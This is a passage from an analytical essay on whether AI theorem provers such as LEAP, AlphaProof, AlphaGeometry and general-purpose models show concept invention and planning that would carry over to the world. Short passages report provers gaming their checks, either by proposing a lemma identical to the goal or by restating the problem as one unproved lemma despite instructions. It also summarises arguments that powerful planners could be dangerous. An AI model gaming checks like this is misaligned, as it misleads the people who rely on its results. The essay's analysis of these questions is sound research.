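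Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from Dunn and Radziwiłł themselves. If "invented abstractions" means new concepts, the proof is strong evidence against premise 1, because the problem was undoubtedly hard and the experts best able to recognise their field's ideas found only those ideas in the proof.

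The proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force also followed a plan that mathematicians already had. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it one of the expected paths. The plan is to numerically compute an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Carrying this out was very difficult, and Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI to do it.

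The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much less well understood. Tao wrote on the day of its release that, on a very early look, it seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. Both are existing theories, but Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof, and its 17 million lines could contain an original idea.

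An earlier result shows how hard it is to predict which existing ideas will be enough. Before the full proof, Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line to 67.2%. Anthropic presented this as an example of AI taking mathematicians' own ideas further. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. He may well have been right about them, since Tao's description of the eventual proof suggests that it used different tools, but showing that one set of existing ideas can't solve a problem doesn't rule out the others.

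In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the Riemann proof draws on existing mathematics. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs, including human proofs such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps were spread the most widely, equivalent to an even split across 12 fields. The proof also had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%.

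This fits the view that AI is unusually good at combining distant ideas, but the method could not have detected a new concept. It assigns every step to one of 35 existing fields based on the names of files and results, so even a completely original definition would be assigned to one of them. Zador, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, does report that as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

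A better method would be to study the parts of the proof separately. In the interview with Patel, Tao explained that Lean makes this easier, because every lemma in a Lean proof has an exact statement. An expert can skip the lemmas that look routine and concentrate on any that look unfamiliar and that the main argument relies on heavily. Mathematicians could also use AI to remove parts of the proof, simplify others and see what is essential.

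The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight they can understand and share, and that the AI proofs do not. Their argument doesn't show that a proof lacks new concepts, because a definition can work in Lean without anyone understanding it. If anything, people might find it hardest to recognise concepts very unlike their own.

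Some evidence suggests that AI systems form fewer reusable concepts than people do. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research questions. Daniel Litt estimated that AI systems had collectively solved six to eight of them. In remarks quoted by Bessis, he observed that people often develop useful new objects and terminology while writing a solution, but that the models "usually just plow ahead". Bessis also describes a 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, which the company Math Inc. produced with AI. The file is correct, but it lacks the general definitions that would let mathematicians build on it in mathlib. Both examples are from early 2026, so current systems may do better.

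The answer also depends on how new a concept has to be. The Riemann proof must contain a vast number of lemmas that nobody had written down before. If each of them counts as an invented abstraction, premise 1 easily holds, but it then requires only choosing useful intermediate statements. If only concepts that open up a subject count, the quasi-Riemann proof is a counterexample to it. Connections between existing subjects are somewhere in between. Descartes linked algebra to geometry, and Ord counts the result as a new field.

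Explaining a connection sometimes also requires a new concept. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a number from the theory of modular functions, is one more than 196,883, a number from the study of a huge symmetry group called the Monster. Anyone who saw both numbers could have noticed this. Richard Borcherds proved that it was no coincidence, partly by using a new kind of algebra he had invented.

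### From mathematical concepts to other subjects

If a machine became very good at inventing mathematical concepts, Premise 2 would require that it could also invent them in other subjects. The argument for this is that turning a recurring pattern into a concept seems to be the same activity in any subject. A program that had learned to do this in geometry and number theory might be able to do it in chemistry.

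The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh argues in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that mathematical concepts suit the minds that use them. These concepts save memory and effort, and many rely on intuitions from ordinary life. For example, mathematicians treat certain functions as points in a space so that they can use their sense of distance to see facts that would otherwise take pages of inequalities. If people need such intuitions to form concepts, then forming concepts draws on far more than mathematics. A machine with different limits might need different concepts, and would not have to base them on ordinary life.

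Venkatesh illustrates this with an olympiad problem that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved. The task is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough. The only answer is *a* = *b* = 1. Venkatesh began by considering remainders on division by a prime number, a standard technique that lets him reuse almost all of school algebra. AlphaProof instead used remainders on division by *ab* + 1, which is usually not prime. In effect, this handles all the prime factors of *ab* + 1 at once. People used to school algebra find this awkward because division no longer always works, but AlphaProof did not have those habits.

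Concepts that suit one purpose can get in the way of another. A standard method for finding the eigenvalues of a matrix (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) is to write the matrix as a product *QR* of two simpler ones, multiply them in the opposite order to get *RQ*, and repeat the process on the result. Under mild conditions, the eigenvalues eventually appear along the diagonal. Venkatesh calls the method a remarkable piece of pure mathematics, but pure mathematicians didn't discover it and few of them know it. He thinks this is because they describe the same facts in more abstract terms, in which swapping the two matrices makes little sense. If experts in inventing concepts can miss a method so close to their own subject, a machine could miss things in a more distant subject.

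The greatest obstacle is probably that other subjects have no quick test of whether a concept is good. In mathematics, a machine can check whether a new definition shortens proofs it already has or helps it find proofs it couldn't find before. Tao told Patel that scientists often have to wait to judge a new idea, because its value depends on what others later do with it. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, his predictions were less accurate than those of the old theory, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. His theory became more accurate than the old one only after Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses. A machine that had learned to keep concepts that brought immediate success would probably have rejected Copernicus's theory.

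Even within mathematics, immediate success can be a poor guide. Heinrich Weber, who did long calculations by hand, worked with a set of functions that gave him simple equations such as *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* − 2 = 0. In the same case, the more elegant function that mathematicians now prefer gives an equation with a 15-digit coefficient, which is hardly a problem with a computer. But in 1952 a schoolteacher, Kurt Heegner, used relationships among Weber's functions to solve a problem that Gauss had posed. A machine would not have needed Weber's shortcut, and might have discarded the functions before anyone discovered their other uses.

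## Planning a long proof and planning in the world

Premise 1 also includes long-range planning. In mathematics, this means choosing what to prove on the way to a theorem, dividing effort among approaches, giving up on those that fail, and keeping partial results. AI provers now do all of this. In principle they could use the same methods to plan a journey, because researchers have known since 1969 how to turn a planning problem into a theorem. But somebody has to describe the world accurately first, and planning in the world involves many difficulties that a prover can ignore.

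### What intermediate statements save

Consider again a prover that has 30 valid steps to choose from at each point and needs 40 steps for a proof. There are about 10⁵⁹ sequences to try. Now suppose somebody tells the prover three statements that the proof passes through, after 10, 20 and 30 steps. It has four separate 10-step searches to do, which in total involve

4 × 30¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵

sequences. At a billion a second, this takes 27 days instead of 4 × 10⁴² years. The four searches don't depend on each other, so four computers could finish in a week. With seven evenly spaced statements instead of three, a single computer would need a fifth of a second.

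The hard part is now finding the statements. A language with 50 symbols has about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, so the prover can't list them all. Even a good shortlist takes a long time to test, because a prover that works backwards from its goal needs a separate search for each candidate, and each search can take a week. Testing a thousand candidates for just one of the three places could take 19 years, and a candidate that turns out to be provable may not help prove the theorem.

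### How AI provers plan

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a system that uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to propose intermediate statements. Given a theorem in Lean, LEAP does the following:

1. The model writes an argument in ordinary language, translates it into Lean, and corrects it in response to Lean's error messages.
2. If that fails, the model proposes some lemmas and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that takes them for granted.
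3. Lean checks that the lemmas really would imply the theorem. A language model then reviews the plan, and rejects it if the lemmas are irrelevant or no easier than the theorem.
4. LEAP treats each lemma as a new theorem and returns to step 1.
5. If it can't prove a lemma, it goes back and tries a different plan. It keeps every lemma it has proved, in case another plan needs it.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. With 128 attempts at each problem but no planning, Gemini solved 20% of the basic problems and 3% of the advanced ones. LEAP solved 83% and 57%. When it couldn't share lemmas between plans, it solved 73% and 40%, so sharing lemmas helped more on the advanced problems.

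The review in step 3 is necessary because Lean can check whether a plan is valid but not whether it makes progress. Any theorem implies itself, so Lean will accept a plan to prove a theorem by first proving the same theorem. When Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer, LEAP expanded the definitions in a goal to get one lemma, then reversed the expansion to get a second lemma identical to the goal. It failed eight times on a competition problem that the full system had solved within two attempts.

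Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, found a similar pattern in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. It often put a problem's whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when they told it not to. It still solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems they gave it.

One of the nine is about two lists of numbers: those whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base 4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians had wondered since 1996 whether, as one counts higher, the share of whole numbers that are the sum of one number from each list stays above some fixed positive level. AlphaProof Nexus predicted that it doesn't, and sketched a proof that relied on four unproved lemmas. It passed these to AlphaProof, which proved three of them in ten minutes. The language model then classed the fourth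 as too big to prove in one go and split off two easier statements, that some powers of 3 and 4 are almost equal, and that the sums leave gaps at those scales. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

AlphaProof Nexus keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model compares them and gives them ratings like those of chess players, and the system uses these ratings to choose which proofs to work on next.

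Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, divide effort by estimating how much it would cost to finish each part of a proof. A plan needs all its lemmas, but a theorem needs only one successful plan, so

cost of a plan = sum of the costs of its lemmas

cost of a theorem or lemma = cost of its cheapest plan

The program always works on the plan with the lowest estimated cost to finish, ignoring what it has already spent. Suppose it predicted that proving a lemma would cost $0.10, but the first plan turns out to need another $0.40. If the prediction counts as much as one attempt, the estimate for a new plan is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.10 × 0.40), or $0.20. This is half of what the current plan needs, so starting again looks worthwhile. Because the estimates are unreliable, the program starts again only if the expected saving is large enough.

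On 80 competition problems, with a limit of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96%. An agent that used the same model in one long conversation solved 80% and cost about 50% more on average. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to splitting the work into shorter conversations, so that the model has less to reread.

Other systems handle parts of the planning differently. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that gives independent lemmas to several agents at once, which saves time but can waste effort. Noam Brown of OpenAI says in an interview (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026) that a team of agents is less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), one agent tries to prove statements and another splits up those that are too hard, while a permanent record lists the statements the first agent has judged not worth pursuing. The system in *Numina-Lean-Agent*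 (2026) also repairs its plan as it goes, for instance by adding an assumption to a lemma that turned out to be false without it.

All these systems surround a language model with a program that organises the work. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model needs this help. They gave it access to Lean and kept it working until it succeeded or the money ran out, without telling it to break the problem into parts. Whenever a checker rejected a proof, a language model summarised the progress and lessons so far, and the work continued from there. One successful attempt took 1,123 such rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the system settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. With a cheaper model, it solved 598 of 672 competition problems. A system that used the same cheaper model but assigned lemmas to separate agents solved 597 over four runs, at a higher estimated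 cost.

The model still had to plan, deciding for itself which lemmas to try and when to change its approach. These results suggest that most of the planning ability was in the model, which its developers had trained for many kinds of work, and that the surrounding programs mostly did the bookkeeping. People sometimes do part of the planning too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff moved agents from other problems to the Navier–Stokes problem after an early success on a related question.

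### Turning a plan into a theorem

The best argument that mathematical planning is also worldly planning is that one can translate between them. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, showed how a theorem prover called QA3 could plan for a robot. One of Green's examples has three axioms:

- In state *s*₁, the object is at *b*.
- If the object is at *b* in some state, pushing it from *b* to *c* produces a state in which it is at *c*.
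- If the object is at *c* in some state, pushing it from *c* to *d* produces a state in which it is at *d*.

Green then asked QA3 to prove that there is a state in which the object is at *d*. To do this, it had to construct such a state:

push(*c* to *d*, push(*b* to *c*, *s*₁))

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to start from *s*₁, push the object to *c*, and then push it to *d*. QA3 worked backwards, finding the last push first and then a way to get the object to *c*. It used the same method to find how a monkey could reach some bananas by moving a box and climbing on it.

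In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman turned planning into SAT problems instead. Suppose block A is on top of block B, and a robot that can lift one block at a time has to put B on top of A. There is a true-or-false variable for each fact at each moment, such as "A is on B at time 1", and another for each action at each step. The formula combines these conditions:

- At time 0, A is on B.
- At the end, B is on A.
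- The robot can take A off B only if A is on B, and afterwards it isn't.
- The robot can put B on A only if neither block is on the other, and afterwards B is on A.
- Nothing changes unless the robot changes it, and it takes at most one action per step.

The solver first looks for a plan with one step. The robot would have to put B on A in that step, but A is on B at time 0, so the conditions contradict each other. With two steps, the robot must put B on A in the second step, because it couldn't have done so in the first. A must be off B by time 1, so the robot must take it off in the first step. These values satisfy every condition, and the actions marked true are the plan.

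Researchers have disagreed about how useful it is to treat planning as satisfiability. Kautz writes in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that the approach began as a way to generate interesting SAT problems and hardly looked like a practical way to plan. By 1996 Satplan, a program based on it, could compete with the best planners. Within a few years other methods had overtaken it, and many researchers dismissed its success as a fluke until Satplan unexpectedly did well again.

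A SAT solver can take planning problems from any field, but whoever writes the formula has to supply all the facts about that field. As with Pythagorean triples, the solver works without any information about what the variables stand for. If the writer forgot to include the rule that the robot can't lift B while A is on top of it, the solver would return a one-step plan that no robot could carry out.

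### Whether all planning is one ability

In online discussions in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, that finding plans that work is one kind of thinking, whatever the subject. On this view, a mathematician and an engineer are both searching for actions that will lead to a result they want. Yudkowsky compared this to driving, saying that training a system to drive red cars very well would also give it nearly everything it needed to drive blue ones, even if it never saw a blue car. He also pointed out that people prove theorems with the same abilities they use to make stone tools and deal with each other.

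*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a follow-up to the discussions, reports the view that the problem comes from the difficulty of searching for powerful plans, so it arises even if the AI only prints its plans and never acts on them. Yudkowsky similarly asked Ngo to imagine a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. If someone gave it a description of the real world as its next hypothetical, it would produce dangerous plans without any change to how it works.

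Ngo thought mathematics relies much more on recognising patterns than running a company does. A chief executive also needs motivation, a long memory and the ability to act coherently over long periods, and a machine might never learn these if its training didn't reward them. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* also cites chess and other grand challenges that AI met with far less generality than people had expected.

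Yudkowsky treated mathematics as more of an exception than the comparison with cars suggests. He thought a machine might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He also expected a system trained to prove theorems to gain dangerous abilities more slowly than one trained for most other work. Shah (2022) summarises his main argument as being about plans that would change the world, and a proof outline is not that kind of plan.

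The evidence from people is also weaker than it looks. Evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so the first mathematicians had to use abilities that had evolved for something else. This shows that abilities for dealing with the world can be enough for mathematics. Premise 2 depends on abilities learned only from mathematics being enough for dealing with the world, which is much less clear.

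### What a prover can ignore

Jain and colleagues describe the state of a proof search as "fully observed", because the program has a complete record of what it has proved and what remains. A robot usually has to find things out as it goes. Green considered a robot that needs to get from *a* to *c* but knows only the way to *b*, where somebody can give it directions. The prover QA3 could plan to go to *b*, ask, and follow the answer. It could do this only because Green had supplied an axiom stating that asking at *b* would produce a route to *c*, which QA3 had no way to discover for itself.

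A wrong step in a proof only wastes some computing time, because the prover can delete it and go back, as LEAP does whenever a plan fails. A planner in the world can also simulate steps before acting, but the results are only as accurate as its model of the world. Once it acts, it may be unable to undo the step, for example if it has dropped a vase or sent an email.

Proved lemmas also stay proved. Splitting a proof works so well because the prover can finish each part separately and put them together at the end. In the world, achieving one subgoal can undo another. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the robot starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to take B off again to reach A. It has to interleave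 the two subgoals by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Something similar can happen in mathematics when a prover needs one number with two properties and the first number it finds has only one of them, but proving one lemma never makes another proved lemma false.

The world can also change while a planner is working. Somebody may move the blocks, or the shop may close. People may even work against the plan. A company that plans to win a rival's customers should expect the rival to cut its prices, whereas a theorem doesn't get harder because someone is trying to prove it. A chess program also faces an opponent, but the rules limit what the opponent can do.

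Before a theorem prover can plan, somebody has to describe the situation in logic. Green reported that people who tried to use theorem provers for planning soon had difficulty doing this. Part of the difficulty is that they must write axioms for what an action leaves unchanged as well as for what it changes. For example, asking for directions doesn't move the robot, but Green had to write this down before QA3 could use it. In a large situation, the prover has to work out after every action whether each relevant fact is still true. McCarthy called this the frame problem.

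Even simple tasks can be awkward to describe and reason about. *How To Clear A Block* treats planning as a kind of proof and considers how to remove everything on top of a block. There could be any number of blocks above it, so the plan has to repeat a step, and proving that the plan always works is surprisingly difficult.

Mathematicians also make mistakes when they describe problems. Moalla and colleagues found that their system could quickly disprove a version of the Poincaré conjecture from a public collection of Lean problems, because whoever wrote it had left out an assumption. Mathematicians proved the actual conjecture two decades ago, so the disproof revealed the mistake, which did no damage. But a plan that satisfies a badly written goal could look reasonable until somebody carries it out.

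As with the school timetable, a trained prover's predictions about which steps are promising may be little help with a delivery problem translated into Lean. Even a small drop in accuracy can make them useless, because one extra plausible step at each point can turn a search of minutes into one of centuries.

These differences are a serious problem for the stronger form of premise 2. Splitting up a goal, comparing the effort different approaches would take and abandoning a bad one are useful anywhere, so a machine that learns to do them in mathematics has learned something general. But it learned them where it could see everything and undo anything, so its success there is weak evidence that it could manage without those advantages.

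### What one would have to add

Suppose a museum wants to use a mathematical solver to plan how to move its paintings to another city. The solver would need a description of the paintings, vans and roads, and a way to keep that description up to date. Somebody would have to specify the exact conditions for moving the paintings safely. The solver would also need to be able to ask questions, detect when a van had broken down, and make a new plan from wherever the paintings were.

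The solver would also have to deal with uncertainty. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the solver couldn't prove that it won't snow. It would have to decide whether a 2% chance of snow justified waiting a day, which depends on how much the delay matters to the museum and what the snow might do. It would need some idea of how drivers, customs officers and thieves behave, and enough experience of transport problems to know which plans were worth considering.

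A solver trained only on mathematics would have almost none of this knowledge, but it might not need to learn it. A general-purpose model has already learned a good deal about vans, customs and thieves, so it could write the description, pass the search to the solver, and revise the description when something went wrong. Together they could plan far outside mathematics. Anyone who wanted to keep a prover harmless by keeping it narrow would therefore have to control what people connected it to, as well as what it learned. LEAP and h1 already contain a general-purpose model, so their success at planning proofs can't show how well a purely mathematical system would plan.

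## Learned provers built only for mathematics

Some specialised provers learn from examples or practice instead of relying only on programmed rules. A prover that solved hard open problems after learning only from mathematics would refute the claim that solving them requires general problem-solving ability, but none is known to have done so. AlphaGeometry learned from geometry alone and solved competition problems. Most of the learned provers that helped settle open problems either began as general language models or worked with one.

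A prover is strong evidence for the narrow reply if its developers started with random weights and trained it only on formal mathematics, because it had no other source of ability. It is weak evidence if they started with a general language model and trained it further on proofs, because the prover may depend on abilities the model already had.

### AlphaGeometry

Trieu Trinh and four colleagues described AlphaGeometry in *Nature* in January 2024. It combines a small language model with a hand-coded deduction engine. The engine starts from the facts of a problem, such as two sides being equal, and applies geometric rules and algebra on angles and lengths until it can deduce nothing new.

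The engine can't add points to the diagram. Many olympiad problems are very hard to solve without an extra point, such as the midpoint of a side, and there are infinitely many points one could add. The language model suggests which to try. To train it, Trinh and colleagues generated their own theorems:

1. A program draws a random diagram.
2. The engine derives every fact it can.
3. For each fact, the program traces back the premises and steps that led to it.
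4. If the proof uses a point that isn't needed to state the theorem, the program removes that point from the premises and makes adding it the first part of the proof.

For example, suppose the diagram is a triangle *ABC* whose altitudes from *B* and *C* meet the opposite sides at *D* and *E* and cross at *H*. The engine derives that *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*. One can state this theorem without mentioning *D* or *E*, but the proof uses them. The program therefore records a theorem about *A*, *B*, *C* and *H*, with a proof that begins by adding *D* and *E*.

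This process produced about 100 million different theorems, about 9% of which needed extra points. The language model had 151 million parameters (adjustable settings), tiny even for 2024. It was trained only on these theorems, without any human proofs or ordinary language.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about one fewer than the average gold medallist. Its deduction engine solved 14 on its own and 15 when OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested extra points to add to the diagrams. GPT-4 alone solved none. Choosing a useful point from infinitely many takes some invention, and a network trained only on geometry did it much better than the leading general model of the time.

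AlphaGeometry can't express about a quarter of the olympiad's geometry problems, let alone problems in other subjects. Geometry is also unusually easy to automate. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement of elementary geometry is true, whereas no algorithm can do this for the arithmetic of whole numbers.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean and can attempt most kinds of mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained its network, which has 3 billion parameters:

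1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual proof steps from mathlib.
3. A version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each one in many ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements.
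4. AlphaProof repeatedly tried to prove or disprove these statements. Whenever Lean accepted a result, the network learned from the steps that led to it.

Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them, because a mistranslated problem is a statement to prove or disprove. The program that assigned the problems gave more attempts to those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time than to those that had become easy or still seemed hopeless.

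At each point in a proof, the network suggests some steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. AlphaProof then follows the step with the highest value of

γ^(*k* − 1) + *c* × *p*^(1/τ) × √*N* ÷ (*n* + 1)

- *k* is the estimated number of steps to a finished proof, counting this one.
- γ is a number below 1, so shorter proofs score higher. If it were 0.99, a step that finished the proof would score 1 here, and a step at the start of a 70-step proof would score about 0.5.
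- *p* is the probability that the network gives to the step, and τ controls how much differences in probability matter.
- *N* is the number of times AlphaProof has tried any step from this point, and *n* the number of times it has tried this one.
- *c* sets how much weight to give to steps that it has rarely tried.

A proof step can split the goal into several parts that all need proofs, whereas a chess player needs only one good move. When a goal splits, AlphaProof concentrates on the part that looks hardest. If that part can't be proved, work on the others is wasted.

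When AlphaProof can't find a proof by searching, it trains again on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and these lead to hundreds of thousands of related statements. AlphaProof practises on them until it can prove the original. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, this extra training raised its success rate from 44% to 58%.

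At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A successor to AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point below the threshold for a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Each of its solutions took two or three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

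Some problems in the competition, such as "find all functions with this property", required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 possible answers for each of these, and AlphaProof eliminated many of the wrong ones by disproving them.

AlphaProof's network can produce only Lean proof steps, so on its own it is almost as narrow as a chess program. But it learned from a lot of human writing before training on Lean, and it relied on a general-purpose model for most of its practice problems. AlphaProof is therefore weaker evidence for the narrow reply than AlphaGeometry, although it covers far more mathematics. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, and that research requires adding new ones.

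### Where the later provers began

Most later provers started from an existing language model. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, which came from a line of models trained on general text and code. It translated problems into 1.64 million formal statements and trained a series of provers on them. Each new prover found proofs that the previous ones had missed, and these proofs were added to the training data for the next.

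*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) compares several newer systems. On the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and Axiom's AxiomProver solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. It combines a fine-tuned model that searches for Lean proofs with a separate process that reasons in ordinary language.

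| Prover | Where training began | General text or code first? | Open problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Random settings | No | None known |
| AlphaProof | Random settings | Yes, code and mathematical text | None known without Gemini |
| Goedel-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | Yes | None known |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A ByteDance language model | Almost certainly | None known |
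| Aristotle | An existing model | Almost certainly | An easier version of Erdős problem 124; problem 728 with help from GPT-5.2 Pro |
| AxiomProver | Unclear | Unclear | Fel's conjecture |

Aristotle proved the easier version of problem 124 in November 2025, with a short proof. Solving problem 728 was a greater achievement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that AI solved with no human mathematical help and no existing solution in the literature. An earlier attempt had settled a version that might not have been the intended one. GPT-5.2 Pro then found an argument for the intended version, and Aristotle turned it into a formal proof.

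GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved several other Erdős problems in the same way that month. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally consider these problems relatively easy, and that at least one wasn't open. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

We can't tell whether AxiomProver's proof of Fel's conjecture supports the narrow reply, because we don't know how AxiomProver's models were trained. The conjecture was a real research question about numerical semigroups, which are sets of numbers like the amounts one can pay exactly with coins of certain values.

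Specialised provers also struggle with unfamiliar mathematics. According to *LAMP* (2026), their developers train them mostly on competition problems and fixed copies of mathlib, so they can fail when someone renames a lemma in the library. In an experiment in *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aristotle ran for tens of hours on each of two research papers about Erdős problems without translating either into Lean. Another system translated both, proving 258 lemmas and theorems. The experiment tested translating known proofs, which is a different skill from finding new ones.

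### Specialised and general systems on the same problems

In 2024 AlphaProof was far ahead of general-purpose models at formal proof, but by 2026 general-purpose models had overtaken the specialised provers. Moalla and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean and kept it working, and it solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, as AxiomProver had.

They also used 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled in ordinary language. AlphaProof had solved 50 of these. The inexpensive general-purpose model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 64, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Mistral's specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 had solved 34, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90.

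A general-purpose model may have been trained on some of the published solutions, but this can't explain its success on open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues retried the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean without AlphaProof. Gemini solved all nine this way, while AlphaProof alone solved none. The full system was still two to five times cheaper than Gemini with Lean on the two hardest problems.

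That comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaProof, because Tsoukalas and colleagues used it without the extra training on variants that had helped so much with olympiad problems. In their tests, two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine, so general training was not enough by itself, and the model's size and quality also mattered.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used a larger set of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, of which AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9%. With only a few simple tools and a similar cost per solution, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. These results show that people can do very well without a specialised prover, but they don't measure general against specialised ability, because AlphaProof Nexus already contained a general-purpose model. Two of the three models were also a few months newer than the one in AlphaProof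 Nexus, and most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

None of this shows that a prover *needs* general ability. AlphaProof's network is small by the standards of 2026, and its developers had largely finished it by July 2024. The companies behind the general-purpose models have since spent enormous sums improving them, partly because they can sell the models for many other uses. A purely mathematical prover might catch up if a company spent as much on it.

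### FrontierMath and First Proof

The conjectures in those comparisons were mostly obscure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose a harder set for Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a person who settled it could publish the result in a leading journal. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean with a budget of $300.

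Of the five general-purpose models tested, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The test included no specialised provers, so the results can't show which kind of system is better at important problems.

In further attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems. One dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed positive fraction, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

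According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Bloom thought a solution to any of these problems would probably contain important new ideas, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods.

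In Epoch AI's other set, Open Problems, each answer is something a computer program can check, such as a polynomial with a certain symmetry. Epoch AI removes each problem once somebody solves it, so the set provides no score for comparing models. The summary *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one in March 2026 and that three other general-purpose models then solved it too. A prover that can write only Lean proofs could not submit an answer to most of these problems.

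Epoch AI also warns that because the problems need checkable answers, they are fairly concrete and "may not require fuzzier mathematical pursuits like 'theory building'". A system could therefore solve many of them without showing that it can invent theories, so the problems are weak evidence for premise 1. Epoch AI adds that mathematics might prove unusually easy for AI because it is formal, as chess and Go did.

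The ten questions in First Proof came from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had already answered them but kept the answers private, so the questions weren't strictly open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* reports that AI solved most of them within a week. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses a version of Gemini, was one of the most successful systems. It solved six, according to most of the experts who checked its answers.

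In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten new questions, and thirty expert referees judged the answers without knowing which system had written each one. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven questions received at least one passing answer. The answers were in ordinary language, and the referees also judged how well they were written and whether they cited earlier work correctly. A prover that writes only Lean would have had trouble meeting those standards, however good its mathematics was.

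### Removing the general training

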